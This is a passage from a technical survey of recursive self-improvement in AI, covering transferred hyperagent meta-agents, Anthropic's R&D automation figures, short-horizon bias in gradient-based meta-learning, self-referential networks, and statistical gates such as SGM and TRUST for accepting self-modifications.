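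The researchers did start one run from a competent grader, the human-designed ProofAutoGrader. After 200 iterations starting with a transferred meta agent, the grader's score on the test tasks rose from 0.67 to 0.70, and its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. But the researchers compared the result with the original grader, not with what the initial meta agent could have produced from the same grader.

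The transferred meta agents had acquired code for tracking performance and a memory that persisted between iterations. In one stored note, a hyperagent recorded that its 55th generation was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that its 64th was better balanced, and that it should combine the two. It later noted that the 66th had overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers. The researchers credit such features with the transfer, but they base this on reading the code, not on an experiment that removed the features. The measure also counts only iterations, and a meta agent may use more tokens in each one if it consults a memory and compares past results.

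### How the transferred agents were chosen

The researchers did not pick the last or highest-scoring agent of each run. They chose the one with the best record of descendants, using

growth(i) = average over *i*'s descendants *j* of (score of *j* − score of *i*) × 0.6ᵈ

where *d* is the number of changes between *i* and *j*. A gain of 0.3 counts as 0.18 in a child and as about 0.065 in a great-grandchild, because later gains say less about the ancestor. Only agents with at least three descendants qualified.

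This measure resembles metaproductivity, except that it averages over an agent's descendants and measures their gains relative to that agent. The choice used only results from the earlier domains, so lucky scores in mathematics grading cannot have influenced it. Each run had produced at least one agent with a much better meta agent, and the results of that agent's descendants were good enough to identify it. But the choice limits the conclusion, because the average agent in the archive may have improved much less.

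### Whether the improvements accumulate

In a further experiment, the meta agents could again rewrite themselves, for 200 iterations on mathematics grading. The best graders reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720) in runs that started from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) in runs that started from the initial agent, a difference that was not significant. The runs from the transferred hyperagents improved faster at first, but with enough iterations, the runs from the initial agent nearly caught up.

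Compared with the earlier test, this result is weaker evidence of compounding. In that test, the transferred hyperagents produced graders that scored 0.630 after 50 iterations with their meta agents frozen. Separate runs that had four times as many iterations and could rewrite the meta agent reached a median only 0.01 higher. The researchers note that gains are harder to achieve at higher scores, and ProofAutoGrader's score of 0.67 suggests there was little room left to improve. When scores are close to a benchmark's practical ceiling, they cannot show acceleration even if the meta agent is still getting better.

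Several parts of the system stayed fixed throughout:

- the language models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet for the changes in every domain but coding;
- the tasks and the method of scoring;
- the number of iterations;
- in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents.

Keeping these fixed makes the comparisons fair and prevents an agent from editing its own score. Any improvement then has to come from better use of the same models. The researchers have tried letting the system edit the parent-selection rule, but describe those results as preliminary. They say their findings "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

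Showing that self-improvement accelerates would take more tests of the same kind. One could freeze meta agents from several points along a lineage and give each the same starting agent and budget. If the gains from one meta agent to the next kept growing, that would be evidence of acceleration. *Hyperagents* compares only the initial meta agent with one later meta agent from each run.

### Evidence from AI companies

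AI companies run a much larger version of this process, in which each model helps build the next. Almost nothing stays fixed between models, because staff, computing power and data all grow as well.

Anthropic has published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of the work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none of the work measured was at AL5. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the measurements are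 meant to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor without human help.

Anthropic reported all of these figures itself, compiling them from internal records such as Slack messages and using its own models to make the ratings. The figures measure who does the work, not how much faster the work goes or how good the next model is at improving its successor. Anthropic has separately reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. That finding is compatible with these figures and does not rule out a smaller acceleration.

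They can both hold partly because speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck.

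Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. But when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey, and noted that its own earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

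Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They ask whether better AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating if there were no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training. In their basic model, this requires

(return to research) × (effect of AI capabilities on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities) > 1

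Algorithmic efficiency is higher when training needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability. The return to research is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each of the two effects is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The middle term is closest to what imp@50 measures, because it describes how much a better model helps produce the next improvement.

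Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that AI development would sustain its own acceleration only if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%, which suggests that AI development is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration. They think the effect has grown recently and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

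The margin is small compared with the uncertainty. Published estimates of progress in algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process include 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. As continuous growth rates, these differ by a factor of 1.8, and that difference alone could put the loop on either side of the threshold. The 9% also comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, so it may share the weaknesses that METR found in staff surveys. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

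Cunningham and colleagues list data that would narrow these ranges, including how companies divide their research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run models for research. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as depending almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A company could come closer to a controlled test by giving two successive models the same research problems, starting code and computing budget, then comparing the systems they produce.

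## Short evaluation horizons in gradient-based meta-learning

A fair comparison of two improvers needs at least one complete run of each. Gradient-based meta-learning uses calculus to tune the rule by which a neural network learns. It has to evaluate thousands of small changes to that rule, which is usually practical only if each run is cut short. This makes it prone to the same mistake as greedy selection. Here, a change is "sound" if it improves the learner's performance at the end of its full training run, a form of long-run value. The convergence theory discussed below uses a different standard.

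### Differentiating through a training run

A network trained by gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope *g* of its loss, a measure of its error, and moves its weights θ a short way downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αgₜ

The learning rate α sets how far it moves. To tune α, a meta-learner runs the network for *K* steps and measures the loss at θ_K. Since α affected every step, the meta-learner also has to track how the weights depend on it. Let uₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to α. Then u₀ = 0 and

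uₜ₊₁ = (1 − αHₜ)uₜ − gₜ

where Hₜ is the curvature of the loss at step *t*. The first term carries forward the effect of α on earlier steps, and the second adds its effect on the current one. Multiplying u_K by the slope of the loss at θ_K gives the *meta-gradient*, the rate at which the final loss changes with α. The meta-learner adjusts α in the direction that lowers this loss and starts another run.

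The same method can tune many settings at once, including the weights of a *learned optimizer*, a neural network that takes gradients as input and outputs changes to another network's weights. This is the layered design, with the meta-gradient update as the fixed outer procedure M.

The number of steps *K* is the *horizon*. Making 5,000 meta-updates with a horizon of 20,000 steps would take 100 million training steps, perhaps to tune only one or two numbers. Researchers therefore often use horizons of about 100 steps and hope that the result also works for longer runs.

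### Why short runs favour small steps

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this hope often fails. They analyzed a *noisy quadratic problem*, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl that may be steeper in some directions than in others. At each step, the learner sees the same bowl with its lowest point shifted at random. This shift imitates the noise in a gradient that a network estimates from a small batch of data.

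In a direction with curvature *h* and noise variance *s*², one step of plain gradient descent changes the expected squared distance from the true minimum, *q*, to

q′ = (1 − αh)²q + α²h²s²

The first term is what remains of the old distance, and the second is the noise that the step adds. The direction contributes hq/2 to the loss, plus a constant that does not depend on the learning rate.

An example with two directions shows the problem. Suppose the steep direction has h = 1, q = 100 and s² = 100, and the shallow one has h = 0.01, q = 10,000 and no noise. Each contributes 50 to the loss. With a learning rate of 1, q stays at 100 in the steep direction because each step moves the learner to a new noisy minimum. With a rate of 0.5, q falls to 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 50 in one step. In the shallow direction, a rate of 1 reduces the distance by 1% per step, and a rate of 0.5 reduces it by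 0.5%.

A greedy schedule uses whichever learning rate gives the lowest loss after the next step. The rate starts at about 0.5 and drops to about 0.02 by step 100. A patient schedule keeps the rate at 1 for 90 steps, then uses 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/11.

| Loss after step | Greedy schedule | Patient schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 99 |
| 50 | 47 | 68 |
| 90 | 46 | 58 |
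| 91 | 46 | 33 |
| 100 | 46 | 12 |

The greedy schedule has the lower loss at each of the first 90 steps. By then it has almost eliminated the loss in the steep direction, but its steps are too small to make much progress in the shallow direction, which still accounts for 45 of the 46 points of its final loss. The patient schedule has been making progress in the shallow direction throughout, but noise in the steep direction has hidden it. Lowering the rate removes most of that noise within a few steps, so the earlier high rate is an enabling change.

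The bias arises only with both noise and unequal curvature. Wu and colleagues prove that when there is only one direction, or when curvature and noise are the same in every direction, the greedy learning rate for plain gradient descent is best for every horizon. Without noise, greedy choices are also optimal if the learner chooses both its learning rate and its momentum, the share of the last step that it repeats. Most neural network training has both noise and very unequal curvature.

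In a version with 1,000 directions, a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached a loss of 4.25. The greedy schedule reached 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed learning rate and momentum.

Wu and colleagues then tested small networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they fitted the initial learning rate and how fast it decays. The best decay exponent for a horizon of 100 steps was more than a hundred times larger than the best one for 20,000 steps. When they ran both schedules for 20,000 steps, the short-horizon schedule ended with over a thousand times the training loss of the other, although the difference in classification error was smaller. Looking only 5 steps ahead during training also made the learning rate collapse, on both MNIST and the CIFAR-10 image set.

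Wu and colleagues removed the noise from the lookahead by using a single batch of data for all 5 steps, but the meta-learner then chose learning rates so large that training became unstable. It had tuned the rates without the noise that was still present when the network trained.

Wu and colleagues had optimized the short-horizon objective thoroughly, so the failures came from the objective, not a poor search. A weaker meta-learner might have got stuck at settings that happened to work well, but the researchers warn against relying on this because improving the meta-learner would then make the network worse. They also note that short horizons are appropriate when the real task is short, such as adapting to a new problem from a few examples.

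### Longer runs and unstable gradients

Differentiating through the whole run would remove the short horizon, but the formula for uₜ shows how this can fail. Each step multiplies the previous derivative by 1 − αHₜ. If that factor has size 1.1 in some direction for 1,000 steps, the effect of the first step grows about 10⁴¹-fold. The curvature also changes as the weights move, so a tiny difference in the learning rate can send the network along a different path. The meta-gradient computed at one value of α may then be exact there but useless as a guide to nearby values.

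*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) describes the short-horizon bias and two practical problems with using complete runs to avoid it. The usual way of computing the gradient needs memory proportional to the run's length, and the meta-learner is updated only once per run. Cutting a run into segments and updating after each one solves these problems but brings back the bias.

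Their method starts from *evolution strategies*, which estimate a gradient without differentiation. The meta-learner adds random perturbations to its settings, measures the loss for each, and moves away from the perturbations that gave high losses. This gives the slope of the loss averaged over nearby settings, which is much less sensitive to sudden jumps. But if each segment starts with a new perturbation, each perturbation is judged only by the loss within its own segment.

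*Persistent evolution strategies* (PES) keep several copies of the learner running from one segment to the next. Each copy *i* has its own sum of all the perturbations it has received so far, ξᵢ. After a segment, the method computes

ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + εᵢ

estimated meta-gradient = (1/Nσ²) × sum over the copies of ξᵢLᵢ

where εᵢ is the new perturbation, Lᵢ is the loss in this segment, *N* is the number of copies and σ² is the variance of the perturbations. A perturbation from the first segment therefore still gets credit or blame for the loss in the last one. The success-story algorithm assigns credit in a similar way.

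Vicol and colleagues prove that persistent evolution strategies (PES) give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed loss over the whole run, and of the true loss if that is quadratic. When they trained a learned optimizer on runs of 1,000 steps cut into segments of 4 steps, PES gave lower losses than the truncated method and more consistent results across random starting points. PES also found the right learning-rate schedule for an MNIST network in runs of 5,000 steps, where truncated evolution strategies settled in the wrong region.

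The proof assumes that the settings being tested stay the same during the run, apart from the perturbations. In practice, the meta-learner changes them after every segment, so the state of each copy partly reflects old settings. Small meta-updates reduce this error but slow down learning. The estimate can also be noisy, because later losses are multiplied by a sum of many perturbations. On a small language task, as the number of segments grew, the variance of the estimate first fell and then rose steadily. An unbiased estimate for a run of 1,000 steps also guarantees nothing about step 100,000.

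PES remains in use. *Celo2* (2026) uses it to train learned optimizers, along with altered versions of the training tasks to improve generalization. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) also uses it, and describes two common ways of choosing the length of the full run. One draws lengths at random on a logarithmic scale, so that a run is as likely to last between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 1,000 and 10,000. The other starts with short runs and lengthens them during training. Both train the meta-learner on some long runs while using less compute than if every run were long.

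### Learning from a later version of the learner

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, look further ahead without differentiating through the extra steps. Their meta-learner runs the network for *K* steps to reach θ_K. It then lets the network continue for another *L* steps, usually with the learned rule for the first L − 1 and an ordinary gradient step at the end. The result is a target, θ̃, and the meta-learner changes its settings φ to reduce

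distance(θ̃, θ_K(φ))

It treats θ̃ as fixed, so it differentiates only through the first *K* steps. It aims to reach θ̃ within *K* steps the next time. For agents that choose actions, the distance is between the behaviours that the two sets of weights produce, not between the weights themselves.

This works if the learner benefits from reaching its later position sooner. Flennerhag and colleagues prove that, with no noise and sufficiently small steps, targets that agree well enough with the downhill direction improve the loss after *K* steps. The guarantee doesn't cover the end of training or the noise that the bias depends on, so most of the evidence for a longer effective horizon comes from experiments.

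On 57 Atari games, a strong agent that tuned its own learning settings had a median score of about 350% of human performance. Replacing its ordinary meta-gradient with a bootstrapped one raised this to about 500%, even with a lookahead of *L* = 1. Matching the agent's estimates of future reward as well gave 520%, and extending the lookahead to *L* = 4, with a small adjustment to gradient clipping, gave 610%. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 30% of the total gain to the longer lookahead and the rest to better-behaved meta-gradients. The scores are averaged over only three random seeds per game, but the agent improved on nearly every game.

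Longer horizons did not always help. In a small grid world where good and bad objects swapped rewards every 100,000 steps, targets too far ahead made the agent slow to adapt. Using the learned rule for all *L* steps, without the final gradient step, could also make meta-learning degenerate, and Flennerhag and colleagues conclude that "some grounding is necessary". Without that step, the target came entirely from the learner's own rule and nothing tied it to the task, which is the same structure as the procrastination paradox.

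### What convergence theory covers

For some forms of meta-learning, there are proofs that the outer procedure settles down. The best-known case is *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It looks for initial weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. With one step, it minimizes

F(w) = average over tasks *i* of fᵢ(w − α∇fᵢ(w))

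where *w* is the initial weights, fᵢ is the loss on task *i* and ∇fᵢ is its gradient. The horizon is a single step, but this is not a bias if the network will really take only one step on each new task.

Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, assume that:

- *F* has a lower bound;
- each task's loss is smooth, with slopes and curvatures that change at a limited rate;
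- gradients vary by a limited amount between tasks, and gradients and curvatures vary by a limited amount between samples of data;
- the inner learning rate is small enough.

For any ε between 0 and 1, MAML then finds a point where the expected size of the gradient of *F* is at most ε, within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the bound on iterations by 100 and the data needed per iteration by 10,000.

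"Sound" here means convergence to a *stationary point*, where *F* is almost flat. This could be a poor local minimum or even a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions. A common shortcut that drops the curvature term from the update lacks even this guarantee. In general, no matter how much data it uses, it cannot reduce the gradient of *F* below a level proportional to ασ, where σ measures how much the tasks differ. Fallah and colleagues propose another shortcut that estimates the curvature term from differences between gradients and keeps the full guarantee.

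These results require a prescribed outer rule. At each iteration, MAML moves *w* approximately downhill on *F*, with a step size that Fallah and colleagues specify from gradient estimates. The proof adds up the expected progress from these steps. If the system also learns its outer rule, the proof no longer applies, because a learned rule may move *w* uphill or take steps of the wrong size. If changes to the system also alter the inner learning rule, *F* itself changes, and progress on the old *F* may not be progress on the new one.

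A designer could restore part of the argument by accepting a learned step only if it lowers a fixed *F* by enough, and taking an ordinary gradient step otherwise. The proof would depend on this gate staying fixed.

### Optimizers that train themselves

Several experiments have removed the fixed outer rule. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reported that a finished learned optimizer could train new learned optimizers from scratch. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) instead started with ten learned optimizers that had random weights and used them to train one another.

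About every three hours, the system compared two of the ten optimizers in the population on 100 tasks. It kept the better one's weights and the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then replaced that trainer with a different one chosen at random from the population. Occasionally it also changed the length of the training segments to 200, 300, 400 or 800 steps.

At first, the optimizers diverged or learned very slowly, because they and their trainers all started out random. After several days, they were about as good as Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer, when Adam used one learning rate for all tasks. Training then sped up, and by the end of the ten-day run on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam with its learning rate tuned separately for each task. The reported tests lasted 10,000 steps, much longer than the training segments, so the optimizers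 had learned to do well over more than a few hundred steps.

The feedback loop is real, but the experiment does not show how much the feedback contributed, because Metz and colleagues do not report a run in which Adam trained the same population. They tested the optimizers on the same kinds of task used to train them, so the results do not establish how well the optimizers generalize. They replaced the outer update rule with a learned one but kept the gate, the method for choosing between optimizers, fixed.

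### Weights that rewrite themselves

*Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes a self-referential network that has no separate trainer and can change all its own weights while it runs. At each step, its weight matrix turns the input into an action, a key, a query and a set of learning rates. The network combines the last three into an update to the same matrix, so each update also affects how the network makes later ones.

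A layer with *N* inputs and *N* outputs has N² weights, far more weights than it produces numbers in one step. To change all the weights, the network has to reuse those numbers. It multiplies every entry in one list by every entry in another, so two lists of 32 numbers can specify changes to 1,024 weights.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber also show that self-reference does not let a network compute anything new. A large enough network with fixed weights and a memory can store a self-referential network's changing weights there and imitate each update. Self-reference matters only when no outside procedure sets the initial weights, because any weights the network cannot edit then keep their initial values.

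*Fitness-monotonic execution* replaces the outer learning rule. The system keeps a collection of network versions, picks one at random, strongly favoring those that have earned more reward per step, and runs it for 1,000 steps. The network changes itself during the run, and the result joins the collection. Unlike the success-story algorithm, this method keeps many versions and rarely returns to the bad ones.

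The self-modifying network was compared with *hill climbing*, which makes random changes of a fixed typical size and keeps the best result. On a simple choice between two levers, one of which always gave a reward, both methods found the right answer after about 40 changes. When the good and bad levers swapped places at random times, the network learned to switch too, provided that it received its reward as an input. On Cartpole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network learned faster than hill climbing and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps.

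Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the Cartpole result as a sign that selection had favoured better ways of self-modifying. A simpler possibility is that the network's updates were more useful than random noise from the start and never improved. Running early and late versions of the network from equally good starting points would help to distinguish the two explanations. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their evaluation minimal, and leave open whether their selection method is a very simple meta-optimizer.

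### Selection that can see past the next generation

A selection method can also have a short horizon. Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, give an exact condition for avoiding it in a toy world. Each individual is a list of numbers, and its fitness is just the first, x⁰. The second number, x¹, is added to x⁰ in every generation, x² is added to x¹, and so on, with random noise at every level:

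x⁰ ← x⁰ + x¹ + noise

x¹ ← x¹ + x² + noise

So x¹ works like a rate of improvement, and x² is the rate at which that rate improves. An increase in x² changes x¹ one generation later and fitness one generation after that.

Suppose two individuals have the same x⁰ and x¹, but one has a higher x². If only the fittest individual survives each round, the one with the higher x² may die out in the first round, before it has any advantage. If two or more survive, both lines can last until the difference affects their fitness. Lu and colleagues prove that selection favours these higher-order numbers if and only if more than one individual survives.

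In simulations with two survivors out of 2,048, fitness grew roughly as *t*ⁿ with *n* levels above the first, and exponentially when the top level was also added to itself. With one survivor, extra levels made little difference. This gives some theoretical support to systems that keep several lineages, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the simulations, each level is simply added to the one below, whereas a coding agent's edits can break the part that makes further edits.

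Adding levels did not always reduce error, even on a simple forecasting task. For a complicated wave, the average error fell from 2.4 with no extra levels to 0.16 with three. For an ordinary sine wave, it fell from 0.066 with no extra levels to 0.00094 with two, then rose to 0.012 with three. A higher level adds another source of noise, which may outweigh its benefit on a simple problem.

### Learning rules found at scale

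The most prominent recent success is a method, published in *Nature*, that discovers rules for reinforcement learning (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). The discovered rule replaces the formulas that people usually write for updating an agent, but the method does not let the learner rewrite its own outer procedure. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, reports that a rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle half of its results, and outperformed earlier rules designed by people.

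The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three benchmarks that were not used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and did better still. This transfer is better evidence than the Atari score that the method found something useful about learning in general.

Oh and colleagues found that the rule makes agents predict features of upcoming events "on moderate time-scales", such as large rewards and how random their own behaviour will be. These predictions concern what happens within a task, not how a change to the rule would affect later changes to it.

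It is hard to judge how much of the success comes from this way of finding rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared the different approaches. The Disco103 results suggest that more varied training environments can matter a great deal, and a fixed outer procedure can also benefit from them.

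## Statistical guarantees over a long series of changes

Every proposed change must pass a gate, which usually relies on noisy test results, before the system keeps it. Suppose a system proposes 100 changes that make no difference and tests each at the 5% level, so that each has a 5% chance of passing. On average it accepts five, and the chance that it accepts at least one is over 99%. The system then builds its next changes on these mistakes.

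Here, a change is "sound" if it has passed a gate with a bounded error rate. The later results on learnability instead require that a change preserve learnability.

### An error budget

To limit the risk over a whole series, the designer sets a total error budget, δ, and gives each test a share of it. One schedule sets the level of the *k*-th test at

αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1))

The kth test may falsely accept a change with probability at most δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 5%, this limit is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the limits for an endless series add up to δ. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the chances for the individual tests, so it stays below 5% however many changes the system tries.

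The tests need not be independent, but each must keep its stated error rate given everything that happened before it.

Stricter tests need more data. To tell success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each agent must attempt about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

independent tasks, where z_α depends on the error level and z_β on the *power*, the chance of accepting a change that really helps. For a single one-sided test at 5% with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. Telling 52% from 50% then takes about 7,700 tasks per agent.

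| Test | Error level | Tasks per agent to detect 52% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Single test without a budget | 5% | 7,700 |
| 1st in a series | 2.5% | 9,800 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 21,600 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 34,600 |

The hundredth test requires about 4.5 times as many tasks as a single test, while halving the gain from 2 points to 1 quadruples the number of tasks any test requires. Small gains are therefore a bigger problem than long series. The comparisons on 60 tasks described earlier could reliably detect only gaps of more than 20 points.

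Running both agents on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because only tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. In He's logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a typical edit changed the result on 13 of 58 tasks. At that rate, detecting a 2-point gain requires about 3,500 tasks, still seven times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

### Reusing the same tasks

Few systems have enough tasks to use fresh ones for every test, so most reuse one evaluation set. Suppose 100 variants all have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts the same 500 tasks. If their results are independent, the best variant will score about 55.6% by luck. An error budget can allow for this by counting all 100 tests.

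Splitting an error budget across the tests does not account for a proposer that learns from the results. If the proposer sees which of the 500 test tasks failed and writes code to handle them, the next candidate will do better on those 500 tasks even if it is no better on others. That candidate's test no longer has the stated error rate, so adding up the shares of the budget gives no guarantee about new tasks.

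### Evidence as winnings from a bet

A conventional test also requires a sample size fixed in advance. If the gate checks after every task and stops as soon as the result looks significant, a worthless change will eventually pass, because every check is another chance for a false positive.

An *e-value* avoids this problem by treating the test as a bet. The gate starts with $1 and bets that the candidate is better than the incumbent, the system as it stands. Whenever exactly one of them solves a task, the gate stakes a fraction λ of its money at even odds:

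wealth ← wealth × (1 + λ) if the candidate solved it

wealth ← wealth × (1 − λ) if the incumbent solved it

If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds $1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20. The gate can therefore check after every task and accept when its wealth reaches 1/α, with at most an α chance of ever accepting a candidate that is no better. Tests that keep their error bound under such repeated checking are called *anytime-valid*.

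The best stake depends on the size of the gain. With a stake of λ = 0.2, 17 straight wins are enough at the 5% level, but a win followed by a loss multiplies the wealth by 0.96, so the candidate has to win more than 55% of the decisive tasks before the wealth tends to grow. For agents that succeed on 52% and 50% of tasks, a stake of 0.04 works better, and the gate needs about 7,500 tasks on average. For agents that succeed on 60% and 50%, the gate needs about 300 tasks with a stake of 0.2. An e-value therefore reduces the number of tasks needed to confirm a large gain when nobody knows its size in advance, but confirming a small gain still takes many tasks.

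### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, replaces the Gödel machine's proof requirement with a statistical gate. Any method can propose changes. A low-compute screening test discards most candidates, and the gate compares the rest with the incumbent on new data. Only these confirmation tests use up the error budget.

The first version had serious faults. One of its rules carried the e-value's wealth over from one proposal to the next, so after a good change raised the wealth to the threshold, the gate could accept a bad one. Its main result was a gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100, an image-classification benchmark, from 30 pairs of trained networks. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues report that the matched pairs show a gain of only 1.54 points and that the larger figure used a different baseline.

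They also stopped counting their results on CIFAR-10 and a simulated lunar landing as certified, because the reported bounds did not support certification. The small sample sizes help explain why. One of their tests uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, which assumes only that the measurements lie in a known range. With 30 differences that could each lie between −100 and +100 points, the test subtracts about 45 points from the average at the 5% level, so a gain of 2 points cannot pass.

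The revised theorem requires that, given the history so far, the *k*-th confirmation have probability at most αₖ of accepting a change that brings no improvement, and that the αₖ sum to at most δ. The probability that the system ever adopts such a change is then at most δ. If the measure of success also stays fixed and the system installs exactly the version it tested, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true score never falls.

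Wu and colleagues handle reused data by making a narrower claim. In a demonstration with an image classifier, they fixed each candidate before drawing 25,000 images at random, with replacement, from a pool of 49,968. Because the new draws are random, the test is valid even if the proposer has learned from earlier ones. But it certifies accuracy only on that pool, and a system could learn the pool without improving on other images.

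The first candidate continued training with a lower learning rate. It was right and the incumbent wrong on 3,941 draws, while the reverse was true on 954, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate scored 0.43 points higher on the development data, but on fresh draws it alone was right 401 times and the incumbent alone 405 times, so the gate rejected it. On separate images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second would have added 0.04 points. The gate worked as intended both times, though two decisions are too few to check a long-run error rate.

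A simulation gives better evidence about the budget itself. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds with known effects and compared the shared budget with a separate 5% test for each confirmation. The larger useful changes added either 0.25 or 0.10 to utility.

| | Separate 5% tests | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Series with any non-improving acceptance | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Series with any harmful acceptance | 0.05% | 0% |
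| Useful changes accepted per series, gains of 0.25 | 5.36 | 5.03 |
| Useful changes accepted per series, gains of 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Final utility, gains of 0.25 | 1.303 | 1.254 |
| Final utility, gains of 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.031 |

Almost all the mistakes the budget prevented were changes with no effect. The budget also caused the system to lose three-quarters of the useful changes in the harder setting. A change worth 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing confirmation at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level used for the tenth confirmation. This was partly due to the choice of test, but no test with the same 512-observation limit could have exceeded 14.6% at that level.

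Confirmation was more useful in another experiment, where the system chose settings for numerical integration. At one level of precision, 76.5% of the series without confirmation accepted a harmful change, compared with none of the 2,000 series under the shared budget. The final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Separate tests did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations. At a stricter level of precision, screening alone made no mistakes.

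A shrinking budget can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt uses at most a fixed number of win-or-lose comparisons, the system will accept only finitely many changes, even if useful ones never run out. The gate can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence for later tests. The earlier table suggests that the extra evidence needed grows slowly if changes worth 2 points keep arriving.

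### Allowing a share of mistakes

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, allow some false acceptances so that more useful changes get through. Their gate, TRUST, limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by at least a tolerance ε.

Let B be the remaining budget, R the number of changes accepted so far, and ρ the fraction of the budget to spend in this round. Apart from an upper limit on α,

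α = ρ × B × (R + 1)

cost to the budget = α/(R + 1)

If a budget of 30% is spread evenly over 30 rounds, each round gets 1%. The first test has a level of 1%, so the gate accepts when its wealth reaches 100. After five acceptances the level is 6%, and a wealth of about 17 is enough. Later tests can be easier to pass because one more mistake would be a smaller share of all accepted changes.

In the proof, a bad change accepted in the current round adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of mistakes. The gate accepts a bad change with probability at most α, so the expected addition is at most α/(R + 1), which is the amount the round subtracts from the budget. The total subtracted never exceeds the budget, so neither does the false evolution rate.

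A language model adjusts ρ after reading the proposal and the history. If it adjusts ρ poorly, it wastes budget on poor candidates, but the guarantee still holds because the model sets the level before the gate receives any results for the current candidate.

The theorem's guarantee applies only if reusing tasks inflates scores by no more than TRUST allows for. TRUST requires stronger evidence from tasks it has used before, and how much stronger depends on a number β. In the main experiments, β allows for reuse making an unacceptable candidate look up to 2 points better than the tolerance permits. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right β from data.

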